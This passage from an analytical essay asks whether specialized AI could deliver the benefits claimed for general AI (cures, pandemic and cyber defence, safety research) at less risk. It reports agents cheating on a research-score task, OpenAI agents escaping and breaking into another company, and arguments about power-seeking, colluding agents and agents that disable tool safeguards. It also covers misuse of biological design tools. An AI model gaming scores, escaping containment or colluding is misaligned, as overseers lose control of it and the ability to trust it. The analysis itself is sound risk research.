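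He thinks AI that falls short of AGI is unlikely to produce such a breakthrough quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and then reach people around the world. Treatments from a superintelligent system would face the same obstacles unless the system could overcome them, but in his model death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If treatments took eight more years to arrive, superintelligence would save fewer people than he assumes. Delaying the launch by a year would still have a downside, because its cures would also arrive a year later.

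For the necessity test, the relevant deaths are those that general AI would prevent and specialized AI would not. Suppose specialized AI delivers the same treatments nine months later, as in the twelve-year example, and these treatments prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 4.7 million people would die because of the delay. But general AI would cause as many deaths on average if it raised the chance of a disaster that killed all 8.2 billion people by just 0.06 percentage points. The comparison would favour general AI more if specialized AI never found some of the treatments, because the deaths they could have prevented would continue every year.

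The surgery analogy also leaves out the conflict between different people's interests. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, whereas a decision to launch superintelligence would risk everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats delay as harmless, but it doesn't explain why a healthy child should have to share a risk that an 80-year-old would choose to take.

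Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculations, and in an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors. Anyone who thinks it matters that humanity has a future would accept much less risk than his models allow. He doesn't claim that his results support a particular policy, but as a rough summary he suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom describes such calls for acceleration as "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

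### Specialized AI with better trials and data

Javorsky proposes several other reforms alongside specialized AI. She would create a national collection of cancer data that links patients' genes and scans to their outcomes. She wants scientists to publish negative results and to run trials that test several drugs together and adjust as results come in. Regulators would approve promising drugs conditionally, require further trials, and quickly withdraw any that failed. Public money would support useful drugs that companies have no reason to develop.

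Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded programme on matching cancer treatments to patients, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

We can reasonably treat new software and new trial rules together as the alternative, because people who want cures can ask for both. But the strict reading excludes more expensive alternatives, so this package would fail it if it cost the public more than general AI. The package also needs legislators and regulators to act, because an AI company can't change the trial rules by itself, though this doesn't excuse a government that could.

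General AI would benefit from the same reforms, so a fair comparison includes them for both. A difference in intelligence matters more as governments remove the other bottlenecks. If reforms halve the trials in the twelve-year example to 4 years, specialized AI delivers the drug in 4.8 years and general AI in 4.04. The gap is still about nine months, but specialized AI now takes 19% longer instead of 9%.

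Even so, specialized AI with reform takes 4.8 years, while general AI without reform takes 8.04. In this example, a government that wanted faster cures would achieve much more by reforming its clinical trials than by waiting for general AI. It could also use existing general-purpose models for some of the work, such as recruiting patients and handling the paperwork that Marcus mentions, without anyone having to build AGI.

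## Protection against pandemics, cyberattacks and other catastrophes

Preventing disasters may be a stronger reason to build general AI than curing diseases, because humanity could recover from a delay in finding cures but not from extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent system that did what people wanted could eliminate or greatly reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, from asteroids to engineered pandemics.

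His argument depends partly on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without superintelligent help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help them handle nanotechnology.

Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first, but only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if it comes second. This is a good argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, but it assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. If nobody ever built it, the chance of survival would also be 90%, or 95% if specialized AI halved the danger from nanotechnology.

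Bostrom adds that the risk from some dangers, such as asteroid strikes, adds up the longer people are exposed to them. This is a reason to hurry only if those dangers are large.

### How large the other risks are

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers will each cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Several of his estimates also appear in the summary of an interview about the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

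| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers, including others he lists | 1 in 6 |

These numbers are one author's judgement, and they predate ChatGPT. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are neither completely objective nor precise, and that he only wants to show the right order of magnitude.

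Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger apart from AI, at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said that most efforts should go into risks that people create. By his estimates, natural dangers are a poor reason to rush to build general AI. He gives no separate estimate for cyberattacks. They could do enormous damage, but it is hard to see how one would kill everyone by itself.

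By Ord's estimates, general AI that halved the risk from engineered pandemics would prevent about 1.7 percentage points of risk, a sixth of what he thinks AI adds. Even removing every danger except AI would reduce the total risk by only about 7 points, if the dangers are independent. Protection from other catastrophes therefore doesn't justify building AI as risky as he thinks it is. Someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does can reject that conclusion.

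The benefit of general AI shrinks further when the alternative is specialized AI. If specialized AI could cut the pandemic risk by 40% and general AI could cut it by 50%, general AI would reduce the risk by about 0.33 percentage points more, or 1 in 300. It would then make people safer overall only if the danger it created exceeded the danger from specialized AI by less than 1 in 300.

### Detecting an outbreak

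Specialized software already looks for outbreaks. The Canadian company BlueDot, whose program scans news reports and other data, noticed unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. Analyzing the genetic material in sewage can also reveal a virus before doctors recognize a new disease. METAGENE-1, a model released in January 2025, was trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater. It works much like a language model, but it processes genetic sequences and can't hold a conversation.

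A general-purpose model could read local news in many languages, compare it with hospital reports and sewage data, and suggest which anomalies to test in a laboratory. As in Claude's search for unusual enzymes, it might notice something nobody had told it to look for, such as an engineered virus unlike any known one. However, the enzyme search is only indirect evidence about detecting outbreaks.

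Earlier detection helps only if governments act on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a month after the first alerts, and many countries did little even then.

### Designing vaccines and drugs

In 2025 Wenxian Shi and colleagues at MIT described VaxSeer, a specialized system that predicts which flu strains will spread and how well each candidate vaccine will protect against them. They tested it on ten past flu seasons. By their measure, its vaccine choices were better than the WHO's in nine seasons for H3N2 flu and at least as good in six for H1N1. VaxSeer benefits from many years of flu data, which nobody would have for a newly engineered virus.

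General-purpose models can help by running the specialized programs. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, a team of language-model agents planned how to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that might block the COVID virus. The agents chose programs such as AlphaFold-Multimer and combined them into a procedure that produced 92 designs. Human scientists tested the designs in a laboratory, and two bound better to recent variants of the virus. Anthropic's protein-design project with Claude used a similar division of labour.

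These results suggest that a general-purpose model could save time when experts are scarce, as they would be in a pandemic. Neither project compared the model with experts who had the same programs, and neither produced a treatment ready for patients.

Most of the wait for COVID vaccines came after they were designed. Moderna and its government partners finalized their vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Even an instant design would have saved only two days of roughly eleven months, while faster trials and more factories could have saved much more. But Moderna was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, so a general AI system might save more time against an unfamiliar pathogen.

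### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might need to buy some. Careful companies therefore compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Specialized software does this narrow task well, although it has to keep up with biological design tools that can disguise a sequence.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs often missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After the researchers and the programs' makers worked together on improvements, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

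In this case, a specialized defence countered a threat from specialized AI. A general-purpose model might help check customers by reading publications and company records to judge whether the buyer has a good reason for the order. Staff can do this too, but more slowly. Even a general-purpose model can't catch a dangerous order at a company that doesn't screen orders.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

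The case for general-purpose models is much stronger in computer security. Their most impressive work there is on vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that an attacker can exploit.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix software vulnerabilities without human help. For the 2025 final, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams together found 54 of them and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. Teams submitted a fix in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task, which is cheap compared with human security research.

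Each system had a narrow purpose, but all the teams received credits for general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Team Atlanta's *Latest News & Coverage*, the winner, Atlantis, is a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks) enhanced with language models. The third-placed team depended much more on language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Its leader said the system would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

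DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, including $82,000 on language models. Cost is a poor measure of how much each part contributed, but competitors clearly still relied heavily on conventional tools.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos for this work. The ability emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working on its own, which is good evidence that general training can produce a valuable specialized skill.

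Mosk compared the companies that had access with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. After the launch, companies with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese companies, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

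Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so that share fell because companies disclosed more flaws. The study therefore shows that the extra disclosures did not help attackers much, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose which companies got access to Mythos. The comparison companies had other AI tools, so Mosk measured the effect of having Mythos instead of weaker AI.

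Other counts are harder to reconcile. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws for the whole project after seven months, by which time Anthropic claimed to have found 37,966.

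Garrity counted 217 fixes using Anthropic's public register, which lists 5,276 flaws as real and distinct. The fixes amount to about 4% of those flaws and 0.6% of the total claimed. His count presumably leaves out much of what companies fixed in their own products, since Mozilla alone reported more than 217 fixes. Even the 4% figure suggests that finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them.

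Volunteers who maintain open-source software do much of the work of checking reported vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones. Mythos may do better on other software, because cURL is unusually well checked, but maintainers would still have to read the false reports.

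*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. It also mentions outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggest that hurried fixes are breaking things. Defenders with this problem may benefit more from a system that writes and tests reliable fixes than from one that finds even more flaws.

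### Whether a specialized code model could do the same

Nie, Li and colleagues (*VulnLLM-R*, 2025) trained a small language model to find vulnerabilities. On their tests it beat o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they say it is at least 30 times smaller. The model also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects when used with software that fetched the relevant code.

This shows that a specialized model can be very good at the job, but this one started from a general-purpose model and learned from the written reasoning of two larger ones. Without general-purpose models, its developers would have needed another way to train it. But those models already exist, so people could keep making specialized versions without building AGI. Nie and colleagues also compared their model with models much weaker than Mythos.

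Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, found that general agents detected far more software flaws than specialized systems did. Of 110 known flaws in C and C++ software, OpenAI's Codex found 66 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 65, though about two-thirds of their combined warnings were false alarms by the study's count. Of two specialized systems tested on the same flaws, RepoAudit found at most two and KNighter found none.

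RepoAudit and KNighter are specialized in a weaker sense than Nie and colleagues' model. Both use a general-purpose language model inside a fixed procedure, and Li and colleagues ran both tools and Codex with GPT-5.4. Their result shows that an agent free to explore a project can beat a fixed procedure, but it does not show that a general model beats one trained for the task.

Missing information explains some of the gap. When Li and colleagues told the systems which parts of each project reserve and release memory, RepoAudit's score on 50 memory flaws rose from 0 to 24. Codex and Claude Code still scored much higher, at 45 and 48.

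Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, thinks the software around a model matters more than the model. In Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, small, cheap models reproduced much of Mythos's analysis of the best-known flaws it had found. But Fort's team had given them the relevant code and some hints. All eight models recognized a fairly simple flaw, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw. When another company, Semgrep, pointed several models to the right files without those hints, none found either flaw. Fort's models were small but general-purpose, so his experiment is mainly evidence about size rather than specialization.

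Many companies may not need the strongest model. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables says that most can start with existing, cheaper models. AISLE combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further on security work. OpenAI offers a similar compromise with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a defender-focused version of a general-purpose model (Mascellino, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, 2026).

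On the strict reading of the necessity test, specialized AI currently fails in cyber defence, because nobody has shown that a specialized model can match Mythos. The moderate reading is more favourable, because small and specialized models find many real flaws, and finding more has limited value when there are too few people to fix them. On either reading, Mythos is an existing general-purpose model, so its success is a reason to let defenders use such models but not a reason to build AGI.

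### Whether only general AI can defend against general AI

Proponents of general AI can reply that attackers will have it too. A hacker with a model like Mythos could search for weaknesses day and night, and a company with weaker tools would fall behind. Once attackers have such models, this is a good argument for giving defenders equally strong ones. Mosk warns that restricted access already creates an imbalance between companies in different countries.

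Protecting people from cyberattacks that general AI makes possible does not justify creating that danger in the first place, and the same is true of an epidemic it helped to start. Suppose there would be 100 serious cyberattacks a year without general AI, 180 if only attackers had it, and 90 if both sides had it. A company that supplies defenders after attackers already have general AI prevents 90 attacks a year. But a company whose work gives it to both sides prevents only 10, because the other 80 would not have happened without general AI. If specialized tools could have reduced the original 100 attacks to 85, general AI would leave people slightly worse off.

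A developer might answer that rivals will build general AI anyway, so the fair baseline is 180 attacks. This is reasonable if true, but it needs evidence about what rivals can do and whether they would agree to stop. The argument is weakest for the leading company. On a US government test of how well models attack software, which Mosk cites, Anthropic's Mythos scored 57.2, while the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. Anthropic may have expected others to catch up, but it was not responding to an equally strong model that attackers already had.

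General AI is not the only defense against attacks that use general AI. A DNA-screening program can block an order for a dangerous sequence without being as general as the AI that designed it, and fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it. General AI has an advantage when an attacker can switch between many kinds of attack and defenders can't prepare for each in advance. How much general AI defenders need should depend on how often this happens.

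### AI that does safety research

Some developers hope AI will also help make more powerful AI safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic by having agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

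Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For every problem, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

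The study also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Usually, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported as successes came from cheating.

The same Claude model had failed to produce an acceptable paper in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues gave it a score to improve. Much safety research has no such score, because developers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does.

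Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that using AIs to do alignment research could lead to false confidence even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Evidence from many copies of one model may also contain the same mistake. Suppose ten safety checks each have a 10% chance of missing a fatal problem. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the checks are independent, but one in ten if they all have the same blind spot.

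Automated safety research would not be a reason to build AGI even if it worked perfectly. Its main purpose is to make powerful general AI safe, and without such systems there would be much less to make safe. It is a good reason to use existing models for safety work, since people already depend on them and they have faults worth fixing. It may even favour waiting, because if today's models can do useful safety research, developers could use them for it during a pause, without first building more powerful systems.

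## Whether specialized systems are less dangerous

Specialized AI counts as an alternative under the necessity test only if it does less harm than general AI and provides similar benefits. AI can do harm in at least three ways. People may lose control of a system, so that it pursues something they don't want and they can't stop it. Somebody may deliberately use it to hurt others. Or the system may do its job badly, as when a screening program misses a tumour. A system can be safe in one of these ways and dangerous in another. For example, a program that designs poisons on request will never resist being switched off, but it would greatly help someone planning a murder.

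### Why limited abilities make a system easier to control

People who worry about loss of control think an AI agent may learn the wrong goal and then resist correction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system trained to find its way out of mazes. If a green arrow marked every exit during training, the system may have learned to look for green arrows instead of exits, and would then follow one to the wrong place in a new maze. That mistake is harmless, but a very capable agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power over people, because money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

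"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by Joe Carlsmith, focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people. AlphaFold arguably has the first property, but it makes no plans and has no model of people.

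Carlsmith thinks specialization would help even with systems that have all three properties. He thinks an AI that was brilliant at one kind of research but bad at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy would be much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. People could predict and correct its behaviour more easily. It would also struggle to gain or keep power, so it would usually do better by cooperating. He compares this to hiring a contractor who cares only about his own money. This can work if the client keeps him away from the company's bank account, but it may fail if he is good at hacking.

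*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into the range of actions a system can take, its goals, and its intelligence, which includes its knowledge. The paper claims that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. It considers a system without goals the safest kind, even if its knowledge is general. A specialized agent has a goal, but it has little knowledge outside its subject, and developers can restrict what it does.

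One of their examples is an agent that operates robots in a drug laboratory. Suppose its goal is to produce as many promising results as possible, and it discovers that a badly calibrated sensor makes more results look promising. The agent might ruin months of experiments before anyone noticed. But if it knows only about chemistry and can only move samples and set temperatures, it can't copy itself to another company's computers or talk a technician into helping it.

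Bengio and colleagues say that if developers choose a subject that excludes skills such as hacking and persuasion, they can be very confident that the system will not escape by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job. Developers of general systems can't be as confident, because these systems may acquire skills that nobody meant to teach them, as Claude Mythos did with hacking.

Nobody has tested these arguments on systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, and he describes his estimate as subjective and highly unstable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has less reason to favor specialization.

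### General agents that exceeded their authority

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in Transformer, says that loss of control is a risk only with AGI. This is probably true of a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, but general-purpose agents have already done things their operators did not authorize. In a serious case in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and ended up breaking into another company. The cheating by Chen and colleagues' agents was trivial by comparison, but they also broke the rules of their task to get a better score.

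AlphaFold, a weather model and the laboratory agent all lack the skills to break into a company, so the break-in could not have happened if developers had built only systems like these. However, an agent that could only attack software might have done the same thing. The incident is good evidence that general agents can be hard to contain, but it is weaker evidence that specialized agents are safer, because nobody has put both kinds in the same situation and counted how often each exceeds its authority.

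### Specialized agents that are still dangerous

Carlsmith warns that specialized agents can also be very dangerous. An agent skilled at hacking and copying itself could spread across the world's computers, one that controlled automated weapons could fire them, and one that was good at manipulation could decide an election. A system's safety therefore depends more on which skills it lacks than on how many it has. A highly specialized cyber-defence agent, for example, can still have the skills it would need to escape.

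Bengio and colleagues add that specialized agents might collude. Suppose one agent manages a company's investments, another writes its advertisements and a third maintains its computers. None of them could take over the company alone. But if working together against the company's interests would make each agent's goal easier to achieve, they might do so even though nobody programmed them to. A specialized agent might also build a more capable version of itself.

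Agents can collude only if they have goals, can communicate, and understand what the others can offer. A protein predictor and a weather model meet none of these conditions, so the danger of collusion is a reason to be careful about connecting many specialized agents, but it doesn't count against building more systems like AlphaFold.

Carlsmith also points out that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems can act as one general agent. This is a problem for Drexler's collection of AI services, which needs something to coordinate it. If a scientist coordinates the services, the work is slower but nobody has created a general agent. If an AI coordinates them and can act without approval, it can use the other systems for any skill it lacks, so the limits on each system no longer provide much protection. Specialized AI therefore tends to become less safe as it gets closer to doing everything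 general AI could do.

### Misuse of drug and biology models

Specialization protects much less against deliberate misuse, because the person misusing the system supplies the goal and general knowledge that the system lacks and takes the actions it can't.

In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a specialized system can be dangerous without help from a chatbot. They worked for a small drug-discovery company whose AI proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. As a thought experiment for a conference, they set it to seek toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made the new molecules, and some of the predictions may be wrong.

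The danger of a drug-design model is hard to remove because it comes from the same ability as the benefit. The model can avoid toxic molecules only if it can identify them, so removing that ability would also make it worse at designing safe drugs.

Biological design tools could do even more damage than chemical ones, because a virus can spread from person to person. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues, 2024) describes these tools as narrow but highly capable and warns that they could help with several steps in developing a biological weapon. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead writes that they may be more dangerous than chatbots. But Frosst and Hooker (2024), of the AI company Cohere, reviewed the research and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They found much of the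 evidence was speculative or came from studies with weak methods.

*Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a later, more systematic assessment of 57 leading tools by RAND, a US research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should examine each one individually. Some of the red tools can predict which mutations might help a virus evade people's immunity. Vaccine designers need similar predictions, and VaxSeer's forecasts of which flu strains will spread are a related but harmless example.

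Many of these tools are easy to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) are fully open source. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

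*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents handle potentially dangerous biological tasks, notes that developers of openly released models can't control who uses them or recall them once people have downloaded them. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and withdraw it. An openly released biological model can therefore be harder to police than a far more capable general-purpose model that its developer hosts.

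This difference comes from how developers release their systems, not from specialization. Some general-purpose models are also free to download, and Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its program for designing proteins. A government could reduce the danger of misuse by requiring similar restrictions for the riskiest specialized tools.

An expert may not need a general model to cause harm. Transformer argues that someone with the right training and bad intentions needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. Another of its articles, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says people would need biological design tools to create the new organisms that experts fear most.

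The same tools have weaknesses that limit the danger for now. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that large biological models still have difficulty predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and perform poorly on cases very different from their training data. An attacker who wanted something new would therefore often get unreliable predictions. Even with a good design, the attacker would still have to make it, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to stop the order.

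### How general models could help less skilled people

Biological design tools are hard to use without training, because a user has to choose the right program, prepare the data correctly and understand the technical results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that general agents could take over much of this work. Such agents could be dangerous even without discovering any new biology, because they could let people who lack the expertise use existing tools.

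Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents based on language models can already manage their first interactions with biological tools. That is far from designing a pathogen, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing the agents' design abilities next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but larger studies need to confirm this. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, considers this kind of help, from both language models and open-source biological tools, the most immediate misuse risk.

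Helping unskilled people could greatly increase the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million would start an epidemic if they could. If only 30,000 people have the necessary skill, there is about a 3% chance that any of them would want to. If general agents gave the same ability to 3 million people, about three of them would want to. Better biological design tools instead increase the harm that each attacker could do.

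The Frontier Model Forum thinks that general agents and biological tools may be more dangerous together than apart, and that safeguards inside the tools are unlikely to be enough because an agent may ignore or disable them. This is a problem for medicine, because a general model that operates specialized programs is also one of the most promising arrangements for research, as in Anthropic's protein-design project. If developers gave up the general model, beginners would lose its guidance, but experts could still use the specialized tools.

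### Why bounded tasks are easier to test

AI can also hurt people by accident. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that specialization makes mistakes easier to find and contain. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where programmers divide a large system into modules that each do one clearly defined job, and can then test each module separately. One example is SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a short code that people can use to check whether the file has been altered. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly, and nearly all complex software now relies on it.

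El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to combine specialization with specification, which means stating exactly what a system should do and what it can't do safely. A system that only turns an image into a risk score, for example, needs no access to the internet, other files or a keyboard. Engineers can block access to all of these to limit the damage from a fault or hack.

The more kinds of task a system does, the more testing it needs. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure give them that confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A general assistant that does 500 kinds of task would need 1.5 million such tests to provide the same assurance about each, and its users would soon give it new kinds of task. Success at one task is some evidence of success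 at similar ones, which would reduce the number of tests needed, but testers often can't tell in advance which tasks are similar enough.

A well-defined task also lets researchers set a limit on failures in advance, as they did in the Swedish mammography trial. A hospital could run a similar trial for one use of a chatbot, but not for everything its staff might ask it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also think that large, general models are easier to attack. The more adjustable numbers a model has, the more an attacker can influence it by planting false training data. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives attackers more ways to write prompts that get around its rules. And general models learn from huge collections of web pages, in which malicious or private material is hard to find and remove.

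But many useful tasks are hard to specify, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. Full instructions for translating a text or drafting an email might be impossibly long, and people disagree about which posts a social network should remove. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and by what procedure, much as a constitution sets out how to make laws without listing the right ones. This may produce fairer decisions, but testers can't use it to check whether a particular translation is correct.

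Even a task that sounds narrow can involve situations the designers didn't anticipate. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the car's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Driving is a single task, but designers don't control what happens on the road. Limiting a system's inputs protects better than narrowing its task, but the protection is imperfect. AlphaFold, for example, has trouble with proteins that have few known relatives.

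General models may also be more accurate on average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention Stein's paradox, a statistical result implying that learning from three or more sets of data together can produce a smaller overall error than learning from each separately. They object that this argument for general models ignores the extra computing and the danger from false or private data. A hospital might reasonably prefer a system that makes slightly more mistakes if it knows when to expect them.

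Their definition of specialization is unusual because it depends on how many tasks outside users can ask a system to do. A huge language model that a company offered only as a translator would count as specialized. Restricting the model this way would make it easier to test but would leave its knowledge of hacking and persuasion intact. Developers can therefore make a general model more reliable by limiting its uses, but Bengio and colleagues' argument about control depends on limiting a system's knowledge, actions or goals.

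### When specialized AI is less risky

Specialized AI has its clearest safety advantage in loss of control and its weakest in misuse.

| Danger | Type of system | How dangerous it seems | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Specialized predictor, such as AlphaFold | Very little danger | Strong, because it has no goals and takes no actions |
| Loss of control | Specialized agent | Less than a general agent, unless it can hack or manipulate people, or works closely with other agents | Moderate: good arguments but no direct comparison |
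| Loss of control | General agent | Greater | Moderate for serious incidents, weak for human extinction |
| Misuse | Biological design tool | Could help experts do more harm | Moderate: expert ratings and computer experiments |
| Misuse | General-purpose model | Could help less skilled people with more of the steps | Moderate to weak: early tests, with larger ones still needed |
| Unreliable behaviour | Specialized system with bounded inputs | Easier to test, but can fail on unfamiliar cases | Strong |
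| Unreliable behaviour | General system with open-ended uses | Has too many uses to test fully | Strong on the difficulty of testing, weaker on which makes more mistakes |

Replacing general agents with programs that only make predictions, such as weather models and mammography systems, would almost certainly reduce the risk. Specialized agents with few possible actions and no skill at hacking or persuasion would probably reduce it too, as long as people coordinate them.

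Drug discovery is harder to judge, because an alternative to general AI would presumably include many more powerful biological models. Suppose general AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control and a 1% chance through misuse, or about 5% in total. If specialized AI reduced these chances to 0.1% and 0.4%, the total would be 0.5%. But if developers released dangerous biological models to everyone, the chance of catastrophic misuse might rise to 3%, for a total of 3.1%. Specialized AI would still be safer than general AI, but by much less.

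The result reverses for someone who thinks general AI has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control. That person would put its total risk at 2% and consider the openly released biological models more dangerous. Choosing those models would avoid the risk of losing control of an AI, but nobody could stop a person from misusing them. A government could avoid most of this trade-off by restricting access to the few most dangerous models, since 29 of the 57 leading tools in the RAND assessment were neither red nor amber.

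## Whether specialized AI is a realistic option

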